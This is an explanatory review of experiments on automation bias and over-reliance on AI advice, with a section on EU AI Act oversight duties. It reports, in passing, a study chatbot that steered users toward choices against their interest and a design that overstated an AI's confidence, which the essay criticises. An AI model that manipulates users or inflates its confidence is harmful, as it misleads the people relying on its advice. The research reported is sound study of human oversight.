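The forcing steps cut over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but people also accepted slightly fewer right answers, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. These rates give a *d′* of roughly 0.2 without forcing and 0.5 with it, so people probably became a little better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and also less willing to accept advice. Per 100 questions, they accepted about four fewer wrong answers and rejected about four more right ones, which is worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer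 is worse than rejecting a right one. But accepting every suggestion would have given 75% accuracy, well above that of either group.

The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a delay. In the alien experiment described earlier, deciding first reduced the acceptance of bad advice but raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

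Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it, though the dislike was mild. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the others (2.95 compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences were not significant.

The benefit was clearer for people high in "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. On questions the AI got wrong, they chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement 2% of the time without forcing and 11% with it. For people low in the trait, the rise from 3% to 6% could be due to chance, although they did get better at finding the right ingredient to remove. Some participants may also have made little effort. The researchers excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited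 because they kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. A conscientious caseworker may already do some of the thinking these steps required, and would then gain less from them.

### Where forcing fails

Forcing steps don't always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence with advice from a biased AI. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias the advice introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

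One possible explanation is that thinking harder helps only if the reviewer has evidence that could expose the error. Anyone who looks closely at a photo of a meal can see the rice that the AI missed. But violence is hard to predict from a case description. And bias against a group is a pattern across many cases, so a reviewer may see nothing wrong in any one of them.

Rewording the AI's advice did protect people from its bias in a similar setting. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions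 stayed unbiased. But a flag may have just as little influence when the AI is right. Participants seem to have accepted less of the AI's advice rather than judged it better, which helps only if the advice is worse than the reviewer's own view.

The kind of thinking the step asks for may matter too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that write a plan before they carry out a task, such as summarising product reviews. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed such plans and the resulting drafts for writing tasks. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental load. Doing both was no better than identifying assumptions alone, and possibly worse. Yet users thought the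 "what if" question was more helpful, so an agency that chose between the two by asking its staff might pick the less effective one.

Checking assumptions may work better because it focuses users on the plan's likely faults. If a plan assumes that every review is about the current version of the product, the user can check whether that is true. Imagining a different step gives the user an alternative plan but doesn't show whether the original was sound. As with the meals, though, over-reliance could fall partly because users reject good plans along with bad ones.

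Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no sign that forcing people to respond to a warning helped in longer conversations. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them towards a choice that was not in their interest. Of those who received a warning at that moment, 53.7% still followed the chatbot, compared with 63.0% of those who also had to write a response to the warning. With 30 people in each group, the higher rate could be due to chance.

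### Why explanations often persuade

Buçinca and colleagues, like Koch, suggest that people often take an AI's explanation as a sign of competence instead of studying it for faulty reasoning, as intended. If so, explanations make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Even people who read the explanation of a wrong answer may be persuaded by it, since it is an argument for that answer.

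The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows the effect clearly. Its 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from a language model that was right about 75% of the cars. Everyone saw the model's overall verdict. Some also saw two separate verdicts, one based only on the photos and one only on the specifications, and some received short explanations.

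| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct judgments | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Plus separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% | 0.24 | −0.47 |
| Plus explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| Plus both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% | 0.38 | −0.56 |

(The values of *d′* and *c* are calculations from the rates at which people followed the advice.)

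The richest display made people follow right advice more often and override wrong advice less often. They became more willing to accept advice in general (a shift in criterion), while the differences in how well they told right advice from wrong (sensitivity) were small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy rose only because the AI, which was right 75% of the time, was more accurate than the participants. If the AI had been less accurate than its users, the same display would probably have lowered their accuracy.

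When the separate verdicts agreed with each other, showing them made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The share of right advice that people followed rose from 70.8% to 80.0%, and the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing conflicting verdicts changed almost nothing. The researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. Participants had no way to know this. Agreement between two sources is often a good sign in everyday life, but here both verdicts came from the same model.

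The displays described how the AI had reached its verdict but gave participants no new evidence about the car. A person can understand such a description perfectly without learning whether the verdict is right.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues offer a different account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They propose that people weigh the benefit of engaging with a task against the effort it takes. Someone who engages can either solve the problem alone or verify the AI's answer. If checking the explanation is as hard as solving the problem, the explanation doesn't reduce over-reliance, because engaging takes no less effort. In five studies with 731 people, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise them, explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than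 solving the task.

In the earlier example, checking a recommendation to stop payments was worthwhile if the caseworker could prevent less than 0.25 units of harm by spending the time on other files instead. Suppose the check takes five minutes, and she could prevent 0.4 units on other files in that time. She should then accept the recommendation unchecked. An explanation such as "bank records inconsistent with declared income" doesn't change this, because she still has to read all the records. A list of the three suspicious deposits, with dates and amounts, might cut the check to one minute. She could prevent only 0.08 units on other files in that minute, so checking becomes worthwhile.

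A quicker check may also miss more errors. If she looks only at the three deposits, she won't notice that one of the accounts belongs to somebody else. The full check catches 60% of wrong recommendations, but the one-minute check is still worth making if it catches more than about 22%.

Results from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fit this account reasonably well. In one experiment, 27 people had to infer the missing part of visual patterns. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. When they also saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not, at 48.8%. It is hard to check a verbal description of a pattern without working out the pattern oneself.

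In another experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 60% of them.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice replaced by the right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Plus AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Plus expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
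| Plus probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With the AI-written explanations, people accepted more right answers and also corrected more wrong ones. A change of criterion alone can't do both, so this is good evidence that explanations can improve judgment. People could check each explanation against the text of the question, which may be why it helped here and not with the patterns. But each group had only 20 people, and the cost account doesn't explain why explanations written by experts helped so much less. (The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of wrong answers, so one of them is probably a mistake.)

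Another approach combines explanation with cognitive forcing by explaining only part of the answer, so that the reviewer has to work out the rest. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that in a 2025 experiment by de Jong and colleagues, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but were less effective than complete solutions. The account based on the effort of checking would predict this, because a complete solution is easier to check. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe work by Danry and colleagues in which people were better at judging whether arguments were logical when an AI framed its explanations as questions than when it simply explained. For the caseworker, the question might be "Does the deposit of 3 May come from an employer?", which directs her to the relevant evidence but leaves the conclusion to her.

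### Adjusting the number

A badly calibrated score can be corrected by recalibrating it. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether this changes how closely people's decisions follow an AI's predictions. In one task, 150 people saw a predicted chance of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve a loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could change their rating. Recalibration cut the ECE of the predictions from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but people's decisions followed the recalibrated predictions only about as closely as the original ones.

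Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the recalibrated score for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, an account of risky choice by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The standard formula for the perceived probability is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

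With the value they used for Americans, *γ* = 0.71, a stated 90% feels like 79%. To make a reviewer feel 90% sure, the screen would have to show about 97%. (The approximation printed in the paper turns 90% into 99.8%.) With this adjustment, people's decisions followed the predictions more closely in both tasks, but their stated trust in the system did not change measurably.

The results show that people followed the predictions more closely, but they don't show that people became better at telling good predictions from bad ones. The rain participants had nothing else to go on, so following an accurate forecast was sensible. The loan participants also had the borrower's details, and anyone who noticed something the system had missed should have followed it less. Recalibration may still be useful, since in the city-photo experiment described earlier, people gained more accuracy from an AI whose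 displayed confidence matched its real accuracy.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately overstated the AI's confidence. They used data from thousands of interactions to train a model of how people respond to advice, then used that model to find the displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers. In tests with hundreds of people on four tasks involving images, text and tables, overstating the confidence could improve the outcome even if the original score was well calibrated. The outcome measure combined the accuracy of people's final answers with their confidence in them.

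Exaggerating the AI's confidence can offset the underweighting of AI advice described earlier, but it only moves people's decision criterion and doesn't help them spot errors. It also misleads the person who has to decide. Suppose a designer assumes that caseworkers underweight the AI as much as the online fact-checkers did, and so has the screen show a true 87% as 91%. A caseworker who believes that number and applies her 90% threshold will stop payments that she should continue.

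The amount of exaggeration needed also varies from person to person. The radiologists in the study mentioned earlier gave the AI so little weight that a designer would have to show them 99.98% instead of 90%. Reviewers who later learned how often answers with inflated scores were wrong would have good reason to ignore the score. A tribunal that read the inflated figure in the file would take it for the real probability.

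A reviewer needs the true probability to apply a threshold, combine the score with her own evidence and justify the result. A defender could reply that the calibrated number misleads people too, since 90% feels like less, and that what matters to claimants is whether the ruling is right. That is a fair point about a casual user deciding whether to cancel a picnic, but it is weaker for the reviewer.

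### Withholding the score or the advice

An agency might leave out a score that people use badly. In the LSAT experiment, accuracy was 47.0% with the AI's probabilities and 48.5% without them. People who saw the probabilities accepted fewer of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, as one would expect if the numbers had simply made them more cautious. With the visual puzzles, a group of 20 who saw probabilities had the highest accuracy of any group, 60.5%, but the groups with AI support did not differ significantly. In the meal experiment, a message stating the AI's confidence when it was unsure also made no significant difference.

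The scores did contain useful information. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5% if the system had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and kept the person's answer otherwise. That is 9 points higher than people achieved when they saw the same probabilities. They made this calculation after the experiment, so a new test might show a smaller gain. Still, the scores seem to have been more useful for deciding whether the AI or the person should answer than for helping people judge the AI's advice. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment also suggested this.

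An AI can also abstain, giving no advice on some cases. With the informative score from the first table, an AI that abstained on the 20 answers it rated at 20% would leave 80 answers, of which 76 are right. A reviewer who accepted all 80 would accept 4 wrong answers instead of 20, without being any better at telling right from wrong. She would have to decide the other 20 cases herself. The AI would be confident in all 4 of the remaining wrong answers, and she might check them less carefully if she believed it gave advice only when it was sure.

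When an AI withholds advice on some decisions, people's reactions depend on how expert they think they are. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised on either all of them or only some. Self-described experts accepted more of the advice they received when the AI sometimes abstained, while people who didn't see themselves as experts tended to accept less. The self-described experts also accepted less and less advice over the experiment when the AI always gave it, and abstention softened that decline. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's recommendations with one's own judgment.

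The AI's advice in this experiment was always appropriate, so accepting more of it could only help. The results are therefore about under-reliance and can't show whether abstention makes people better at catching wrong advice. The researchers chose at random when the AI would abstain, to separate people's reaction to abstention from any improvement in the advice. A real system would abstain on cases that are hard for it, which are often hard for people too.

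The participants knew that the AI would sometimes give no recommendation. A caseworker who doesn't know this may assume that a file without a recommendation has no problems, and commit an omission error. The screen therefore has to distinguish "no undeclared income found" from "no recommendation".

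## Warnings, training, feedback and accountability

An agency that buys its AI system from a vendor may have little control over what the screen shows. It can still try to change how caseworkers use the system by warning them about errors, training them, telling them how past cases turned out, or making them justify their decisions.

### Warning people about errors

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants played clinicians diagnosing an imaginary disease. They judged whether each tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. They classified 60 samples with an AI's recommendation above each picture, then another 25 without the AI. The AI was right about 50 of the 60 samples but always wrong about the ten with one particular mix, such as 60% dark cells and 40%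 light. The table shows how often participants misjudged samples with that mix.

| What participants were told | Wrong with the AI | Wrong after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** (175 students) | | |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| **Experiment 2** (198 people online) | | |
| AI can reduce human error | 30% | 28% |
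| The same, plus a warning | 17% | 14% |
| **Experiment 3** (243 people online) | | |
| AI can reduce human error | 35% | 24% |
| The same, plus a warning | 32% | 15% |
| The same, plus a warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

(The figures for Experiment 2 are averages over two versions of the task. The warning was that AI systems are fallible and can be biased.)

The bottom row shows that the task was easy. Most of the mistakes in the other rows therefore came from following the AI, and some persisted after the AI was gone. Vicente and Matute (2023) found this persistence in earlier experiments with the same task, reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*.

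The warning clearly helped in Experiment 2. In Experiment 3, the warned and unwarned AI users did not differ significantly, either with the AI or after its removal. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still gave some protection after the AI's removal, because the unwarned group then made significantly more mistakes than people who had never used the AI, while the warned group did not. But testing the warning requires comparing the warned group with the unwarned group, and the difference between their mistake rates (15% and 24%) could be due to chance. Because both experiments used the same warning, averaging their results is more informative. On average, mistakes were about 24% with the warning and 32% without it while people used the AI, and about 14% and 26% after its removal. The warning therefore probably works, though less well than Experiment 2 suggests.

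The evidence that wording matters is weaker. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy because only the group that heard "20% wrong" did significantly better than the group that heard nothing. That difference was significant only in the second half of the samples with AI advice, and the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly from each other. Kim and Song, whom they cite, also found no difference between the two wordings, although people given either one accepted less of the AI's advice than people given neither.

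Knowing the error rate also doesn't seem to be enough, since a reviewer can know that one recommendation in six is wrong without knowing which one. At the end of Experiment 1, participants estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The group that had heard nothing had made the most mistakes, even though its average estimate of 22% was the closest to the true figure of 16.7%. In Experiment 3, more than 80% of the people with AI advice said they had noticed errors.

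These warnings did not make people reject good advice. In all three experiments, participants misjudged only about 1% to 2% of the samples that the AI labelled correctly, with or without a warning. The invented warning described earlier, by contrast, made the reviewer reject right and wrong answers alike. The real warnings probably worked better because anyone who looked at the sample could see the answer, so a warning that made people look also made them more accurate. In the city-photo experiment, the answer was much harder to see, and people who learned that the AI was overconfident or underconfident rejected more of its correct advice. A warning should therefore work best when the caseworker can quickly check the recommendation against the bank records, and do more harm when she can only guess.

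Warnings worked less well in other studies. Vicente and Matute describe one by Vered and colleagues in which people still followed wrong advice after learning about the AI's limitations. In a study by Gaba and colleagues, a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

### Teaching people how the system fails

Skitka's second flight experiment, in which some students flew with a co-pilot, also compared three kinds of instruction. One group was told that they could check the automated aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another that they must. The third group was also told that they must check, and was taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them.

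| Instruction | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, and these are the errors people make | 2.59 |

Skitka found that only the explanation significantly reduced commission errors, and even then students followed 43% of the wrong instructions. None of the three reduced omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect on either kind of error. A reminder that appears with every instruction, right or wrong, doesn't help people identify the wrong ones. The same is true of a line such as "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of every recommendation.

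Experiencing an aid's failures may teach people more than having them explained. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the other half.

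The students then ran the system for 100 minutes. The aid handled most of the faults correctly, but it missed the tenth and thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth, which was the last. (One student did not follow the instructions, which left 23.)

| | Trained with missed alarms | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests per minute when no alarm was on | 19.1 | 14.4 |
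| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |

Students who had experienced missed alarms in training monitored the system more closely and were much more likely to notice the first fault that the aid missed. The other group had caught up by the second such fault, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. The training therefore mainly helped students learn that lesson before a real failure, which is still valuable if the first failure causes an accident.

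The training didn't help with the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, and the two groups did equally badly. Both groups had checked the aid's earlier diagnoses about equally thoroughly. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, students who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more carefully, but they did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm. Bahner and colleagues conclude that people judge an aid's functions separately, so training has to include failures of each one. For example, a caseworker who has seen the system overlook undeclared income may still believe it when it wrongly reports some.

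Checking didn't always stop the students from following the aid's wrong diagnosis either. On earlier faults, those who spotted the wrong diagnosis had looked up an average of 89% of the relevant information, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed it had looked up everything they needed to prove it wrong. They may have trusted the aid over the evidence, as in strong automation bias, or may not have understood what the readings meant, and an instruction to check would not help in either case.

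These experiments were small, and none of the training eliminated the errors it was meant to prevent. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is fair if "prevented" means eliminated, but Skitka's explanation reduced commission errors by about a third.

### Considering the opposite

Psychologists have also trained people to resist biases unrelated to automation. In a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, people with strong views on the death penalty read studies that supported and opposed it. Those who were asked to be fair and objective still favoured the evidence for their own side. Others were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if its results had been the opposite. This instruction, called "consider the opposite", largely removed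 the bias.

It probably worked better than a request for fairness because it told people what to do. The caseworker could ask herself, "Would this deposit look suspicious to me if the AI had recommended continuing the payments?" This might reveal that her suspicion comes from the recommendation and not from the deposit, but it can't reveal an error that left no trace in the file.

A single training session can also have lasting effects. Morewedge and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who played a computer game or watched a video about biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), were still less biased at least two months later. The games, which included practice and personal feedback, worked better than the videos.

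Neither of these studies involved advice from an AI, so their results may not carry over to reviewers. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, what people learned about one function of an aid did not carry over even to another function of the same aid. In the closest test with AI, by Ghosh and colleagues, a "what if" question reduced over-reliance less than identifying assumptions did.

### Learning to read a confidence score

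Reviewers can learn what confidence scores mean by seeing whether past answers were right. Li and Steyvers's earlier experiment shows how quickly this can happen. In each of 50 trials, 200 online participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right, immediately learned the answer, and received a cent for each correct judgment.

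The dots didn't help participants, because there were equal numbers of each colour. Participants could succeed only by learning how the score related to the outcome. The AI was right half the time in every group, so always accepting or always rejecting its claims would have given 50% accuracy.

| AI's confidence score | Best rule | Right in first 10 trials | Right in last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
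| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to interpret the overconfident score as well as the standard one. They got better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, rather than just rejecting more of its answers. Over the experiment, the share of the overconfident AI's wrong answers that they accepted fell from 62% to 19%, while the share of its right answers that they accepted rose from about 72% to 92%. These rates correspond to a rise in *d′* from about 0.3 to 2.3.

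Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how people translate the AI's stated confidence *x* into a perceived probability *v* that it is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The number *b* is baseline trust. It determines how people read a score of 50%, where the last term is zero. Their sensitivity to the score is *w*. If *w* is zero, they ignore the score, and if it is negative, they take high confidence as a bad sign. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every score at face value.

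Participants started with an average *b* of 0.60 and *w* of 0.69. For a stated 50%, the log-odds of *v* are 0.60, so *v* is about 65%. For a stated 90%, they are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, so *v* is about 89%. Participants therefore began by taking high scores almost at face value and treating middling scores as higher than stated.

After each trial, the model compares the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, with the expectation *v*, and adjusts both numbers:

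$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g - v), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\,\log\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The learning rates *α<sub>b</sub>* and *α<sub>w</sub>* control the size of the adjustments. Suppose the AI states 90% and is wrong. The participant had put the probability of it being right at 0.89, so *g* − *v* is −0.89. In the overconfident group, the average learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*. With these rates, *b* falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and *w* from 0.69 to 0.59, and the participant will read the next 90% as about 82%. An error at a score the participant already distrusted would change *b* and *w* much less.

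By the end, the average *b* was −1.9 in the overconfident group and 2.5 in the underconfident group. This means the overconfident group read a stated 50% as about 13%, and the underconfident group read it as about 92%. The model matched 75% of participants' individual judgments.

The reversed score was much harder to learn. In the last 20 trials, 44% of that group were right at most 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Those who failed to learn still stopped trusting high scores and treated the score as meaningless. Their average *w* ended at 0.01, compared with −2.15 for those who learned. People seem to start out believing that high confidence is a good sign, and many can give up that belief without being able to adopt the opposite one.

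### Why most reviewers can't learn this way

The experiment shows what people can do in very favourable conditions. Before rounding, the AI's scores had an AUROC of about 0.998, whereas the stated confidence of the four language models from the first section had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60. Feedback can teach a reviewer to use a score only if the score is informative. The participants also had no evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's claim, so the experiment did not test whether people can learn to combine the two.

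Participants also saw errors often, typically about 25 in a session of around nine minutes. A caseworker whose system is right 95% of the time would have to learn the outcomes of about 500 cases to see that many errors.

In practice, the caseworker may never learn whether most of her decisions were right. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder if feedback came late or not at all. An appeal against stopped payments may take months, by which time she has forgotten what made the recommendation convincing. If she wrongly continues the payments, there may be no investigation. Similarly, a judge who keeps a defendant in custody can't find out whether he would have returned to court, and a bank that refuses a loan can't find out whether the borrower would have repaid it.

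Partial feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, people contested 58, of which 20 were wrong.

| How the caseworker learns | How accurate the AI seems |
|---|---|
| She counts only the contested cases | 66% |
| She counts every uncontested case as right | 98% |
| She learns the true outcome of every case | 95% |

She will trust the AI too little if she counts only contested cases, and too much if she assumes that uncontested decisions were correct. More cases of the same kind would not correct either mistake. To estimate the system's accuracy, the agency would have to investigate a random sample of decisions, including uncontested ones.

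Feedback may also help when there is no confidence score to learn, by making people work harder. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, feedback and payment together probably had this effect.

### Making people answer for their decisions

In psychology, accountability means expecting to have to explain and justify one's decisions to someone else. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) distinguishes it from responsibility, an obligation to do something. A caseworker who is responsible for every file is accountable for a ruling only if she expects to have to explain and justify it to someone.

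In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability by having students fly simulated missions with an automated aid and holding different groups accountable for different parts of their work.

| Accountable for | Fewer omission and commission errors? |
|---|---|
| Overall performance | Yes |
| Accuracy of decisions | Yes |
| Speed of response | No |
| Keeping the marker on the target | No |

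Accountability helped only when it covered the decisions the aid could get wrong. Checking a gauge before following an instruction improves accuracy but takes time, so someone who has to justify slow responses has a reason not to check. An agency that asks caseworkers to explain how many files they closed should not expect them to catch more of the AI's errors.

The results with professional pilots were less encouraging. In the 1998 cockpit study *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever their group, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. The researchers found this correlation afterwards, so careful pilots may have been more inclined to say they felt accountable. Professionals may also feel accountable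 already, which would make it hard for an experiment to increase that feeling.

There is little other evidence about accountability and automation. When Wilkins searched for earlier studies in 2019, he found only two, the one by Skitka and colleagues and a 2017 study by Shah and Bliss. Both reported that people monitoring automation performed better when they were held accountable. In Wilkins's own experiment, 40 people played a game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half were told that no data was being collected. The groups differed in how much they shared and in their scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, so it is uncertain whether expecting an interview made people feel accountable.

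Research on accountability between people offers some guidance on how to set it up. In a 1999 review that Wilkins summarises, Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability usually helped most when people knew about it before they decided and didn't know the views of the person they would answer to. People who learn only afterwards that they must explain a decision can do little except defend it, and those who know what their audience wants to hear can agree with it instead of thinking. In an earlier experiment by Tetlock, people who expected to justify their position to someone who disagreed either thought about it in more complex ways or shifted their views.

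A caseworker who knows that her manager likes the AI system could satisfy him by accepting its recommendations. She has more reason to examine the evidence if she knows that she will have to explain some of her rulings, and that acceptances and overrides are equally likely to be selected. But she will be unaware of the reviewer's opinion of the AI only if the agency doesn't reveal its own preference, which is difficult when it has just bought the system.

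Accountability works by increasing motivation, and the experiments with payment and higher stakes suggested that motivation helps only when people have a useful way to act on it. The students in Skitka's study could check gauges that were always right, but a caseworker with no independent evidence and no time to look for any may respond to accountability by choosing whichever ruling is easier to defend.

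## Rules and a working procedure for the person with the final word

Institutions that use AI may also have a legal duty to guard against automation bias. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in employment, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. An AI that recommends stopping benefit payments would probably count as high-risk.

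### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, a tendency the Article calls automation bias.

This duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the benefits agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division doesn't match the causes of the bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the agency controls the caseworker's training, her workload and the five minutes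 she has for each file. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it plausible that the two articles together also oblige deployers to act, but this duty isn't explicit in the text.

Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether making people aware of automation bias reduces it. A provider could treat the duty as a requirement to notify people and just add a paragraph about the bias to the manual. They argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so providers should have to take measures that reduce the bias. The flight experiments described earlier support their doubts about notices, since adding "Verify" to every instruction had no effect.

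The Article also covers over-trust but not the opposite error, rejecting correct recommendations. A provider could comply by making reviewers suspicious of everything the system recommends, and the agency and its claimants would bear the consequences when reviewers rejected correct recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law may deliberately favor human errors over errors that shift power to machines. In the benefits case, that preference protects claimants when the AI recommends stopping payments, but harms them when the AI correctly recommends continuing.

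Enforcement will be difficult too. One bad ruling can't show that a caseworker had automation bias, because careful people also make mistakes. Even with many rulings, a court would need to know which were wrong, and often the only way to test a legal decision is another legal procedure. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers knew about the bias and how long they spent on each decision. The best evidence would come from testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but the two doubt that legislators will require such expensive tests.

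None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the benefits agency's, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Some agencies may have longer, since FEDIL's *AI Act update* lists 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain high-risk systems used by public authorities.

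### Guidance for judges and arbitrators

Arbitrators and judges already have professional guidance on AI. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) lists "cognitive inertia" among the risks for arbitrators who rely on AI. Under the guideline, arbitrators should verify AI-generated information independently, do their own research, and take responsibility for every part of an award. The guideline treats using AI to search the parties' documents as far less risky than using it to decide a disputed issue.

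Other bodies give similar advice. The American Arbitration Association's international division tells arbitrators to evaluate AI output critically and keep their decisions independent, according to Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's 2024 guide aims to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to AI, as Faegre Drinker (2025) reports. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) describes the main risks and ways to reduce them. Hogan Lovells' *Judicial AI guidance updated* notes that judges remain personally responsible for material produced in their name.

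Much of this guidance describes a result without explaining how to achieve it. Ciarb wants an arbitrator's judgment to be "free from confirmation bias", but an arbitrator who has the bias is unlikely to notice it. Being responsible for the decision gives her a reason to look for the AI's errors, but she still needs to know where to look.

Ciarb's template for a procedural order is more practical. Under it, before a tribunal uses AI in a way that could influence its award, it must tell the parties which tool it plans to use and for what, and give them 14 days to comment. The parties know the facts and have a motive to find mistakes. Before a caseworker rules, a benefits agency could likewise show claimants which deposits the AI flagged.

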